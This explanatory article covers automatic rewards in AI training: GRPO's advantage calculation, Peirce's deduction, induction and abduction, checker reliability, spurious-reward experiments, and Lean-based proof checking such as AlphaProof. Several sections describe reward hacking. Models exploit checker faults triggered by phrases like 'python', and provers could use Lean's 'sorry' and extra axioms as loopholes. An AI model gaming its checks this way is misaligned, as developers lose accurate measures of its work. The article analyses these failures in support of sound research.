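# Which kinds of reasoning can be rewarded automatically in AI training

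## Rewards in training and the three kinds of inference

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those models have learned to write by imitating existing text. One of its main uses is to make these models better at reasoning.

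The method needs many rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using 512 scored answers at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. No company would pay experts to read that many, so it matters which kinds of reasoning a computer can score by itself. A computer can clearly score at least some mathematics and programming. To judge other kinds of reasoning, it helps to know how training uses a reward and how to tell the kinds apart.

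### How a reward changes a language model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage and all the later ones with a single formula. Training raises or lowers the probability of tokens, and a coefficient sets the direction and size of each change. In pretraining the coefficient is 1 for every token, so text from a careless forum post gets the same weight as text from a textbook. Fine-tuning on chosen examples keeps the coefficient at 1 but uses better text. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be large, small or negative.

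A tutorial from the AI company Thinking Machines sets out the loop on grade-school mathematics problems. The program takes a batch of problems, has the model generate several answers to each, grades every answer, compares each grade with the average for its group, and trains on the answers weighted by that comparison. The name for the comparison is the "advantage". Older algorithms trained a second network to predict how much reward an answer ought to earn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, drops the second network and uses the other answers to the same question as the yardstick:

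advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers one question eight times and gets it right twice. The two correct answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for a correct answer and 0.0625 for a wrong one. The average over all eight answers is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one. The algorithm then makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

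Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it averages the squared distances, which changes the advantages slightly, to +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. The success rate matters far more, because the formula gives the most weight to whichever outcome is rare in the group. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each of them gets +0.38 and the incorrect one gets −2.65.

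The algorithm limits how much training changes the model in two ways. It caps the gain from changing an answer's probability in a single update, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 when all eight are correct. (The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The model therefore learns nothing from a question it always fails or always solves. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later variant called DAPO filters out questions for which no sampled answer succeeded. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from those questions. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as does the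 Thinking Machines tutorial. The advantages in the earlier example would then be +0.75 and −0.25, but a group with identical scores would still have advantages of 0.

A useful reward has to distinguish between answers. The difficulty of the task also has to be close to the model's current ability, since even a perfect scoring procedure doesn't help if every attempt gets the same score.

In GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so if a model reaches the right number through a mistaken step, training reinforces that step too. DeepSeek accepted this deliberately. Its researchers rewarded correct final answers and put no constraint on the reasoning, because they hypothesized that human-defined patterns might limit what the model could find. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is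 strong evidence that rewarding the outcome alone can improve reasoning, but weaker evidence about any particular line of reasoning, because the reward did not assess the steps.

The advantage is also purely relative, and *The Peril of Preference* (2025) identifies a flaw this causes when rewards allow partial credit. Suppose eight answers all fail, but a partial-credit scheme gives one of them 0.2 and the rest 0. The formula gives the least bad failure an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would have received, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the difference between 0.2 and 1. The training then reinforces a wrong answer because it scored higher than the others. With rewards of only 0 and 1, a wrong answer can never score above its group's average, which is one reason such rewards suit this algorithm so well.

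### Preferences and checkers

This arithmetic is the same wherever the reward comes from. For chatbots, the reward first came from human preferences. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score people would give. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to raise the predicted score. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Wang and colleagues list GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems it produced. It can reward qualities that nobody can write a test for, such as tact in a letter of condolence, but the reward is only a prediction of somebody's opinion.

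Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the opinion with a checker, a procedure that decides whether an output meets a stated standard. The checker may compare a final answer with a known one, or run code against a set of tests. In *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a 2026 reference book on the subject, Kyars also lists formal proofs, the use of software tools and simulated environments, and offers a rule of thumb: "the more verifiable a task, the more we can improve it". He considers writing extremely unverifiable. The rule is a practitioner's generalisation and he gives no measurement for it, but it fairly describes what people in the field expect.

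DeepSeek used both sources, for different kinds of task. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple program could compare it with the correct one. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code on prepared test cases. Answers that kept the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. For general requests, DeepSeek used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model was meant to capture human preferences, but it was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, which compared each pair four times with the answers in random order.

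DeepSeek kept learned reward models away from the reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to this in large-scale training. For example, if a reward model has learned to score long answers highly, the model trained on it will produce long answers, whether or not they are better. To guard against this bias, DeepSeek gave the preferred and rejected answers in its data comparable lengths. Even in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, where helpfulness was part of the aim, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking.

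A checker avoids the need for a learned proxy, but its rewards reflect the true quality of the work only as far as it measures what its designers care about, and checkers make errors too. Some developers describe checkers as a more complete solution. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model for reading documents, applies GRPO with verifiable rewards throughout, on the view that the advantage then reflects the true quality of the work "rather than a learned proxy".

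### Deduction, induction and abduction

A program can easily check a sum or run a test suite. Deciding what an odd experimental result means seems harder to automate. The form of the inference may explain this difference better than the subject matter alone. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three forms of inference in his August 1878 magazine article *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, using a bag of beans as his example.

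In the example, the rule is that every bean in a certain bag is white, the case is that this handful of beans came from the bag, and the result is that this handful is white. Each kind of inference takes two of these statements as given and concludes the third.

| Inference | Given | Concluded | How the conclusion could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | It cannot, if the rule and the case are true |
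| Induction | Case and result | Rule | The bag may hold a black bean that nobody has drawn |
| Hypothesis (later "abduction") | Rule and result | Case | The handful may have come from somewhere else |

Deduction applies a rule we already have. Induction and hypothesis both go beyond their premises, but Peirce carefully distinguished them. We use induction to conclude that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. We use hypothesis to conclude that something exists or happened that is different in kind from anything we observed. For example, someone who finds fish fossils far inland supposes that the sea once covered the land, though they have seen only stones. Peirce thought induction classifies while hypothesis explains, but he considered hypothesis a weak form of argument that often yields only a guess.

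Peirce later changed his account. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he admitted that in a paper from the intervening years he had been so taken up with induction that he "forgot the peculiarities of Abduction", his new name for hypothesis. By then he was using a different schema for abduction. Its first premise is "The surprising fact, C, is observed", and its second is that C is just what one would expect if some hypothesis A held. The conclusion is that "there is reason to suspect that A is true".

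Peirce's schema gives only a reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true. That is enough in his later work, where the three inferences are stages of an inquiry. Abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction works out what else would be true if the hypothesis were, and induction compares those predictions with what happens. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) uses this later version to organise research on language models. If you come home to a wet floor, abduction offers a leaking pipe or a spilled glass as an explanation. If you see a black swan after 99 white ones, induction lowers your confidence that all swans are white, but it takes abduction to suggest that a swan's colour depends on its habitat. In this version, "induction" means testing a rule, where before it meant arriving at one. The change matters less for scoring than it might seem, because both senses involve checking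 a rule against data.

Abduction in this sense may not be an inference at all. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that nobody can get a new idea from the schema, because the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Frankfurt also considered reading the schema as a filter that picks out which ideas deserve a test. He rejected this reading because infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same fact, so the filter would let nearly all of them through. Igor Douven, who wrote the entry, replies that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and that the satisfactory explanations may be few. The reply seems right, but it leaves open what makes an explanation satisfactory. A program can often check whether A entails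 C, but it is much less clear how it would check whether A explains C well.

Many later writers instead use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, a notion that goes back to a 1965 paper by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. In this kind of inference, one compares the available explanations and accepts the best as true, or probably true. Peirce's abduction is part of coming up with theories, while the modern notion is part of assessing them, and Douven finds no reference to a "best" explanation in Peirce's writings on the subject. The two notions would also call for different rewards. Under Peirce's schema, a model that sees the white handful does well if it proposes the white bag as worth checking. Under Harman's, it must compare the bag with every rival explanation and pick the right one, by some standard of what makes an explanation good.

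He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, report that AI researchers most often adopt Harman's version, and criticise it for not specifying what makes an explanation best. Some contexts favour simplicity and others novelty, so benchmarks use one "gold" explanation that reflects the preferences of whoever labelled the data. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms*, stay closer to Peirce. They suggest that in economics, deduction derives a model's conclusions from its assumptions, and abduction is the choice of those assumptions. They class that choice, along with the framing of good questions, as "research judgment".

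To compute a reward without a person, a program needs different information for each kind of inference. To grade the deduction about the beans, it needs only the premises and the conclusion. To grade the induction, it needs more beans from the bag. To grade the hypothesis, it needs the actual source of the handful, which may be unknown.

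## What a checker must do to supply a reward

An automated reward signal is a function that a computer can evaluate by itself. It takes the task, the model's output, and anything the developers prepared in advance, and returns a number. The check often depends mostly on the prepared material. The essay *rethinking verifiability* separates tasks that include a way to check the output, such as a coding task with test cases, from tasks that need privileged information, such as competition problems whose answers the developers already hold.

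The function may also need to check more than what the model wrote. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a model from Tencent that operates a computer through its screen. A record of the model's actions isn't enough to tell whether it completed the task, so when the model stops, a program inspects the final state of the machine and returns 1 or 0.

### Automatic, grounded and robust

People often call a reward "verifiable" without distinguishing three properties. A reward is automatic if no person takes part in scoring the answers. It is grounded if the score depends on a fact, such as whether a file is in a folder, and not on an opinion about it. It is robust if it stays accurate while a model is trained to increase it.

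A reward can have some of these properties without the others. An engineer who loads a bridge until it breaks gets a grounded measurement of its strength, but not an automatic one. A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, is automatic, but its score for a proof is only an estimate of whether the proof is correct. That estimate may usually be right, but training rewards anything that raises the score, including changes that leave the proof just as wrong. A test suite is automatic and grounded in what the code does when it runs, but it may not be robust. If a sorting program faces only three tests, a program that stores the three expected lists will pass them all.

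The three properties also need different evidence. We can tell whether a reward is automatic by reading the set-up, but we need to know what the score depends on to tell whether it is grounded. Robustness is the hardest to establish, because a checker that grades a thousand saved answers correctly may still fail on the answers a model learns to write.

### The conditions for a usable reward

The grader must fix its criteria before it sees an answer. If the criteria change from one answer to the next, GRPO's comparison between answers means little. A grader that picks its criteria after reading an answer may also be persuaded by the answer's own arguments for how to judge it.

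A checker has to be fast and cheap to run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training produced 5.3 million answers to check. At one second per answer, one computer would need about 61 days, and many computers could share the work. An expert who spent ten minutes on each answer would need about 440 working years.

A checker should rarely reward wrong answers (false acceptances) or deny a reward to correct ones (false rejections). According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), model judges tend to give too much credit to incorrect solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones, which is the more common problem in mathematics. For example, a program that compares text exactly will reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". One remedy the paper tests is an appeal, in which a small language model rechecks the answers that the rules rejected.

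Graded feedback can help when every attempt fails, but like partial credit, it can also reinforce a wrong answer. *EFRame* (2025) gives the example of adding a bonus for short answers to an accuracy score. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so training favours the shortest. The paper therefore uses binary rewards wherever possible. Graded feedback seems helpful but optional, unlike the other conditions, which are closer to requirements.

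### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His conditions for a verifiable task are similar to those listed above: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. Four examples adapted from his essay show how far tasks can meet these conditions.

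Sudoku suits automatic checking almost perfectly. A program can confirm that a grid keeps the printed clues and that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. The only doubtful part is ranking incorrect grids, since a grid can satisfy most of the constraints and still be far from the solution.

Code can be rewarded automatically only for the behavior its tests cover. Wei's example is the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. That is true of uploading a photo, but a layperson can't see whether the site stores passwords safely. Wei adds that work done in advance, such as writing test cases with ample coverage, can make checking easier.

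An essay meets Wei's conditions poorly. He notes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Even if a program could check them all, readers would still disagree about whether the essay was good, so it also fails his condition that everyone agree.

The diet recommendation is "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Unlike the essay, the recommendation can be right or wrong, and researchers could agree in advance on a trial and a measure of health. The result would be grounded, but it would come too late to use as a reward in a training run.

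Wei supports the law with the history of benchmarks, most of which were easy to verify and have since been solved. This evidence is weakened by his own observation that a benchmark without his first four properties would struggle to become popular, since the benchmarks people remember are then mostly ones that suited the law from the start. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, is a better example. One of the problems it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, meets all five conditions.

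Whether a task can supply a reward depends on how much work it takes to check an answer, not on how hard the task is to solve. The "asymmetry" in the essay's title is slightly different, because it compares the two. Wei says that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, so the task has almost no asymmetry. But a computer does both instantly, so the task is an excellent source of rewards.

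Even when answers are easy to check, a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, such as finding the prime factors of a 600-digit number. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit from the equations of GRPO, under which a correct solution that has no chance of appearing at the start of training never becomes more likely.

### Small error rates on hard tasks

When correct answers are uncommon, a checker that rarely makes mistakes can still give most of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker rewards every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it rewards all 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 66% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

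With groups of eight answers, nearly four groups in five would contain no accepted answer, and the model would learn nothing from them. In most of the other groups, exactly one answer would be accepted. It would receive the maximum advantage of +2.65, and two times out of three it would be wrong.

Surprisingly, the model may still learn the task. Rad and colleagues show that, in a simplified model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends on a single quantity:

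J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Accuracy rises if J is above 0, drifts if J is 0, and falls if J is below 0. In the example, J is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The average reward is 0.0298. A correct answer always receives far more than that, while a wrong one receives slightly less, 0.02 on average, so training gradually makes wrong answers rarer. By the time half the answers are correct, wrong ones receive only about 2% of the total reward. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards for Python programming tasks and found that learning reversed at J = 0, as their theory predicts.

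This result depends on the false-acceptance rate staying at 2%, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift during training. Suppose the checker's errors all have one cause, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 2% of the wrong answers happen to contain it. Those answers always earn 1, as correct answers do, and all other wrong answers earn 0. Training removes the answers that earn 0. If it keeps the rest in their original proportions, 34% of the model's answers will be correct and 66% will be wrong answers with the phrase. The checker accepts every remaining wrong answer, so the false-acceptance rate has risen from 2% to 100%, J has fallen to 0, and learning stops.

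Worse, the wrong answers with the phrase could take over. In the same theory, when several kinds of answer earn equal rewards, the kind that was most common at the start eventually takes over. Here those wrong answers start at 1.98% and the correct ones at 1%.

The checker did not change in this example. Its false-acceptance rate rose because training made wrong answers that pass more common and wrong answers that fail rarer. This selection can happen without the model intending to deceive.

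*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments with faults of this kind. One checker had a rule that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Training collapsed when the rule applied every time. When it applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. One likely reason is that at 50% a correct answer earns twice as much reward, on average, as a wrong answer containing the trigger. With other faults, including one triggered by the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low instead of collapsing.

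*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, finds the same pattern more widely. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. The review also cites a checker that works without a reference answer. The checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, and according to the review, nobody has directly measured how often such exploitable errors arise during reinforcement learning.

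### Gains from rewards that carry no information

If training improves a model by rewarding correct answers, a reward that ignores correctness should not improve it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

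| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | That same common answer, on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any final answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct answers did. But the effect depended heavily on the model. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random or incorrect rewards.

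Much of the gain seems to come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code as part of its reasoning. It already did this in 65% of its answers before the training, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with every uninformative reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. To test whether the code was a cause of the gain, Shao and colleagues skipped the training and made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 8.2%.

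It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a habit, since they average out and should push no answer up or down overall. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update can usefully change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1, but it can reach the lower one. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the token's probability but no increases, so choices that were already likely become likelier. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting. Given two equally good options, GRPO drifted toward the one that was likelier at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not.

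*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation and argues that when a model is usually right, random rewards go to fewer wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes a third explanation, contamination, in which the model saw the test problems in pretraining and further training brings the answers back. The results of Shao and colleagues partly fit this. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ends, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

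*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and traces the switch to memorised answers to particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model solved through better reasoning, so the evidence for memorisation partly depends on assuming it.

The newest evidence suggests that none of these explanations is complete. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, still found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. They also compared two saved copies of an OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on better data. Both copies trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so neither had luckier data. When the earlier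 copy had written the answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. The best of the later copy's 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average shows that this run was far from typical.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%. Random rewards seem to help when a model already has the ability and something in the prompt triggers it.

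### What a gain in accuracy proves

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the more basic objection that the starting scores may be too low. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score when properly tested. Ordinary fixes such as recommended sampling settings, a higher limit on answer length or a better way to extract the final answer might produce the same gains without training. If so, the model has mainly learned to cope with the format of the test.

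*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, lends this some support. It reports that an irrelevant prompt raises the untrained model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points. Measured from that higher score, the random reward adds about 2 points and the correct reward about 10. This comparison probably understates the rewards' effect, because a better prompt might also raise the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues' objection has the same weakness, because they compared published figures without retesting the models. They show that the evidence for large gains is weak, but the gains could still be real.

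A higher score after RLVR therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the checker. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did, so roughly 7.7 points can be attributed to the checker's information. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of training work somewhat differently. With correct rewards, the model's use of code first rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in plain language, which suggests that it was learning something random rewards couldn't teach.

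The checker's information clearly matters for some models. The OLMo models in Shao and colleagues' experiments improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Mao and colleagues found a stage late in pretraining at which correct rewards work and random ones barely do. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 62 points on the 2024 AIME, about six times the gain that random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same exam. A gain that large is hard to attribute to side effects of the algorithm, but the two models and their training differ so much that only a random-reward run on DeepSeek's own model could settle the cause.

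## Deduction: rewards from proof checking

Deduction is the easiest kind of inference to reward automatically, because a deduction's validity depends only on its form. Peirce's deduction about the white beans has the form "every F is G, and x is F, so x is G". It stays valid if F means "whale" and G means "mammal", or if both are nonsense words. A program can therefore check the step by matching patterns of symbols, without any information about beans or whales.

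A proof is a chain of such steps, and it is valid if every step is. Mathematicians rarely write all the steps down, because their readers can fill in the obvious ones. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to write it in the language of a proof assistant, a program that accepts only statements and arguments with an exact meaning. Most of the systems described below use the proof assistant Lean, whose large public library, Mathlib, contains definitions and proved theorems.

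### From a problem to a reward

Take the problem "Show that the sum of two even numbers is even". The first step is to translate it into a formal statement. In Lean it could read:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces m and n as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second gives two hypotheses, that m is twice some number a and that n is twice some number b. The third is the claim that m + n is twice some number c. The definition of "even" replaces the word itself.

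Next, the model writes a candidate proof:

```
:= by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Each line after the first is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. The first two tactics extract the numbers a and b from the hypotheses. The third supplies a + b as the number c and uses omega, a built-in arithmetic tactic, to confirm that m + n equals 2 × (a + b).

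Lean then turns the tactics into a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument. A small program called the kernel checks that record against the rules of the logic. We have to trust the kernel, but not the model or the tactics. If omega had a bug and produced a false step, the kernel would reject the proof.

Finally, the training program gives a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. It also has to block some shortcuts that Lean offers for convenience. A mathematician who wants to leave a gap can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean only gives a warning. A file can also declare new axioms, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how Google DeepMind closed both loopholes for its prover, AlphaProof. The training environment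 rejects any tactic that uses "sorry". A final check runs Lean again on the original statement and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

This reward is automatic and grounded. It is also unusually robust, because persuasive writing has no effect on the kernel. An invalid proof could earn the reward only through a bug in the kernel or a gap in the checks around it. False rejections are more common. For example, AlphaProof's environment puts a time limit on each tactic, so a valid step that runs too slowly counts as a failure.

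### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking a proof is mechanical because the kernel applies fixed rules to a finite record. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it has a proof. A program could search for a proof by trying all possible proofs in order of length. It would eventually find one if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever.

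This kind of search is impractical even when a short proof exists. If ten tactics look plausible at each step, there are 10²⁰ candidate proofs of 20 steps, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about three million years to check them all. So a reward of 0 may mean only that the model hasn't found a proof, and doesn't show that the statement is false.

Theorem proving is a good task for reinforcement learning because checking a proof takes little compute, as Wei's verifier's law would predict. Training doesn't need an answer key, since the kernel can check a proof of something that nobody has proved before. It still needs a large supply of formal statements, some of them easy enough for the model to prove.

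### How AlphaProof learned

People had formalised far too few problems to train a prover, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated each of about 1 million problems many times, producing about 80 million formal statements.

The prover used a network with 3 billion parameters. The network was first trained on code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, and finally learned from the prover's own attempts. For these attempts, a program picked a statement and randomly chose whether the prover should try to prove or disprove it. The prover searched a tree of possible tactics, using the network to suggest which tactics to try and to estimate how much of the proof remained.

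AlphaProof's reward subtracted one point for each tactic instead of being 1 or 0, so a 12-step proof scored −12 and the network learned to prefer short proofs. When a proof split into parts that all needed proving, only the longest part counted, so parts of 5 and 12 steps scored −12 from that point instead of −17. Hubert and colleagues say this encourages the prover to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

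AlphaProof's training also differed from GRPO in that it discarded failed attempts and used only the steps of proofs and disproofs that the kernel had accepted. As in GRPO, though, the prover learns little from problems it always fails or always solves, so the program that assigned problems prioritized new ones and those the prover had solved only some of the time.

This main stage of training used about 80,000 TPU-days, or 20 days on 4,000 of Google's AI chips. Translating the problems took more computing, about 100,000 TPU-days.

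DeepMind tested the system on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for top school students. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of these required finding an answer before proving it, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to refute the wrong ones. It quickly disproved 99% of them for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

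AlphaProof proved three of the five, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. It did not solve the other two, which were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Each proof took two to three days, during which the prover generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem and trained on them. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave the three proofs full marks. A separate system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

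### Formal and informal proofs in 2026

Competition problems no longer distinguish between the best formal provers. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. It also lists Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

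Some provers now work on research problems, many of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, Aristotle turned an argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro into a Lean proof that settled Erdős Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a search found no earlier solution. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, both with proofs that AI had helped to find. The paper argues that proofs found with AI's help especially need a machine check, because a proof can read convincingly and still be wrong.

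*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the entries on a community wiki about AI and the Erdős problems, using data to the end of June 2026. It found fewer entries for AI working alone than for formalisation, for collaboration with people or for literature searches.

General-purpose models often find an argument in ordinary language first and formalise it afterwards. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on open problems from a version of its Astra model. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. The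 files are good evidence that the proofs are correct, but they don't show what rewards were used to train the model.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. The advisory group of mathematicians it consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

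The warning proved right within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. By its count, about 42% of the main results had a formalisation. Lean catches sign errors because the next step no longer follows. For the rest of the results, readers have to look for such mistakes themselves.

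### Rewards for proofs in ordinary language

A proof in ordinary language needs no translation, but no kernel can check it. An OpenAI model wrote its 2025 IMO solutions in prose, and three former winners of the contest graded them. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had objected to training on such proofs because "you can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

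DeepSeek's answer was to train a model to do the grading. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 problems that call for proofs, and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematical experts graded a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. A second model, which DeepSeek calls the verifier, then learned to predict these grades by reinforcement learning. It had to list a proof's flaws and give a score, and its reward, if it kept to the required format, was

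1 − |its score − the experts' score|.

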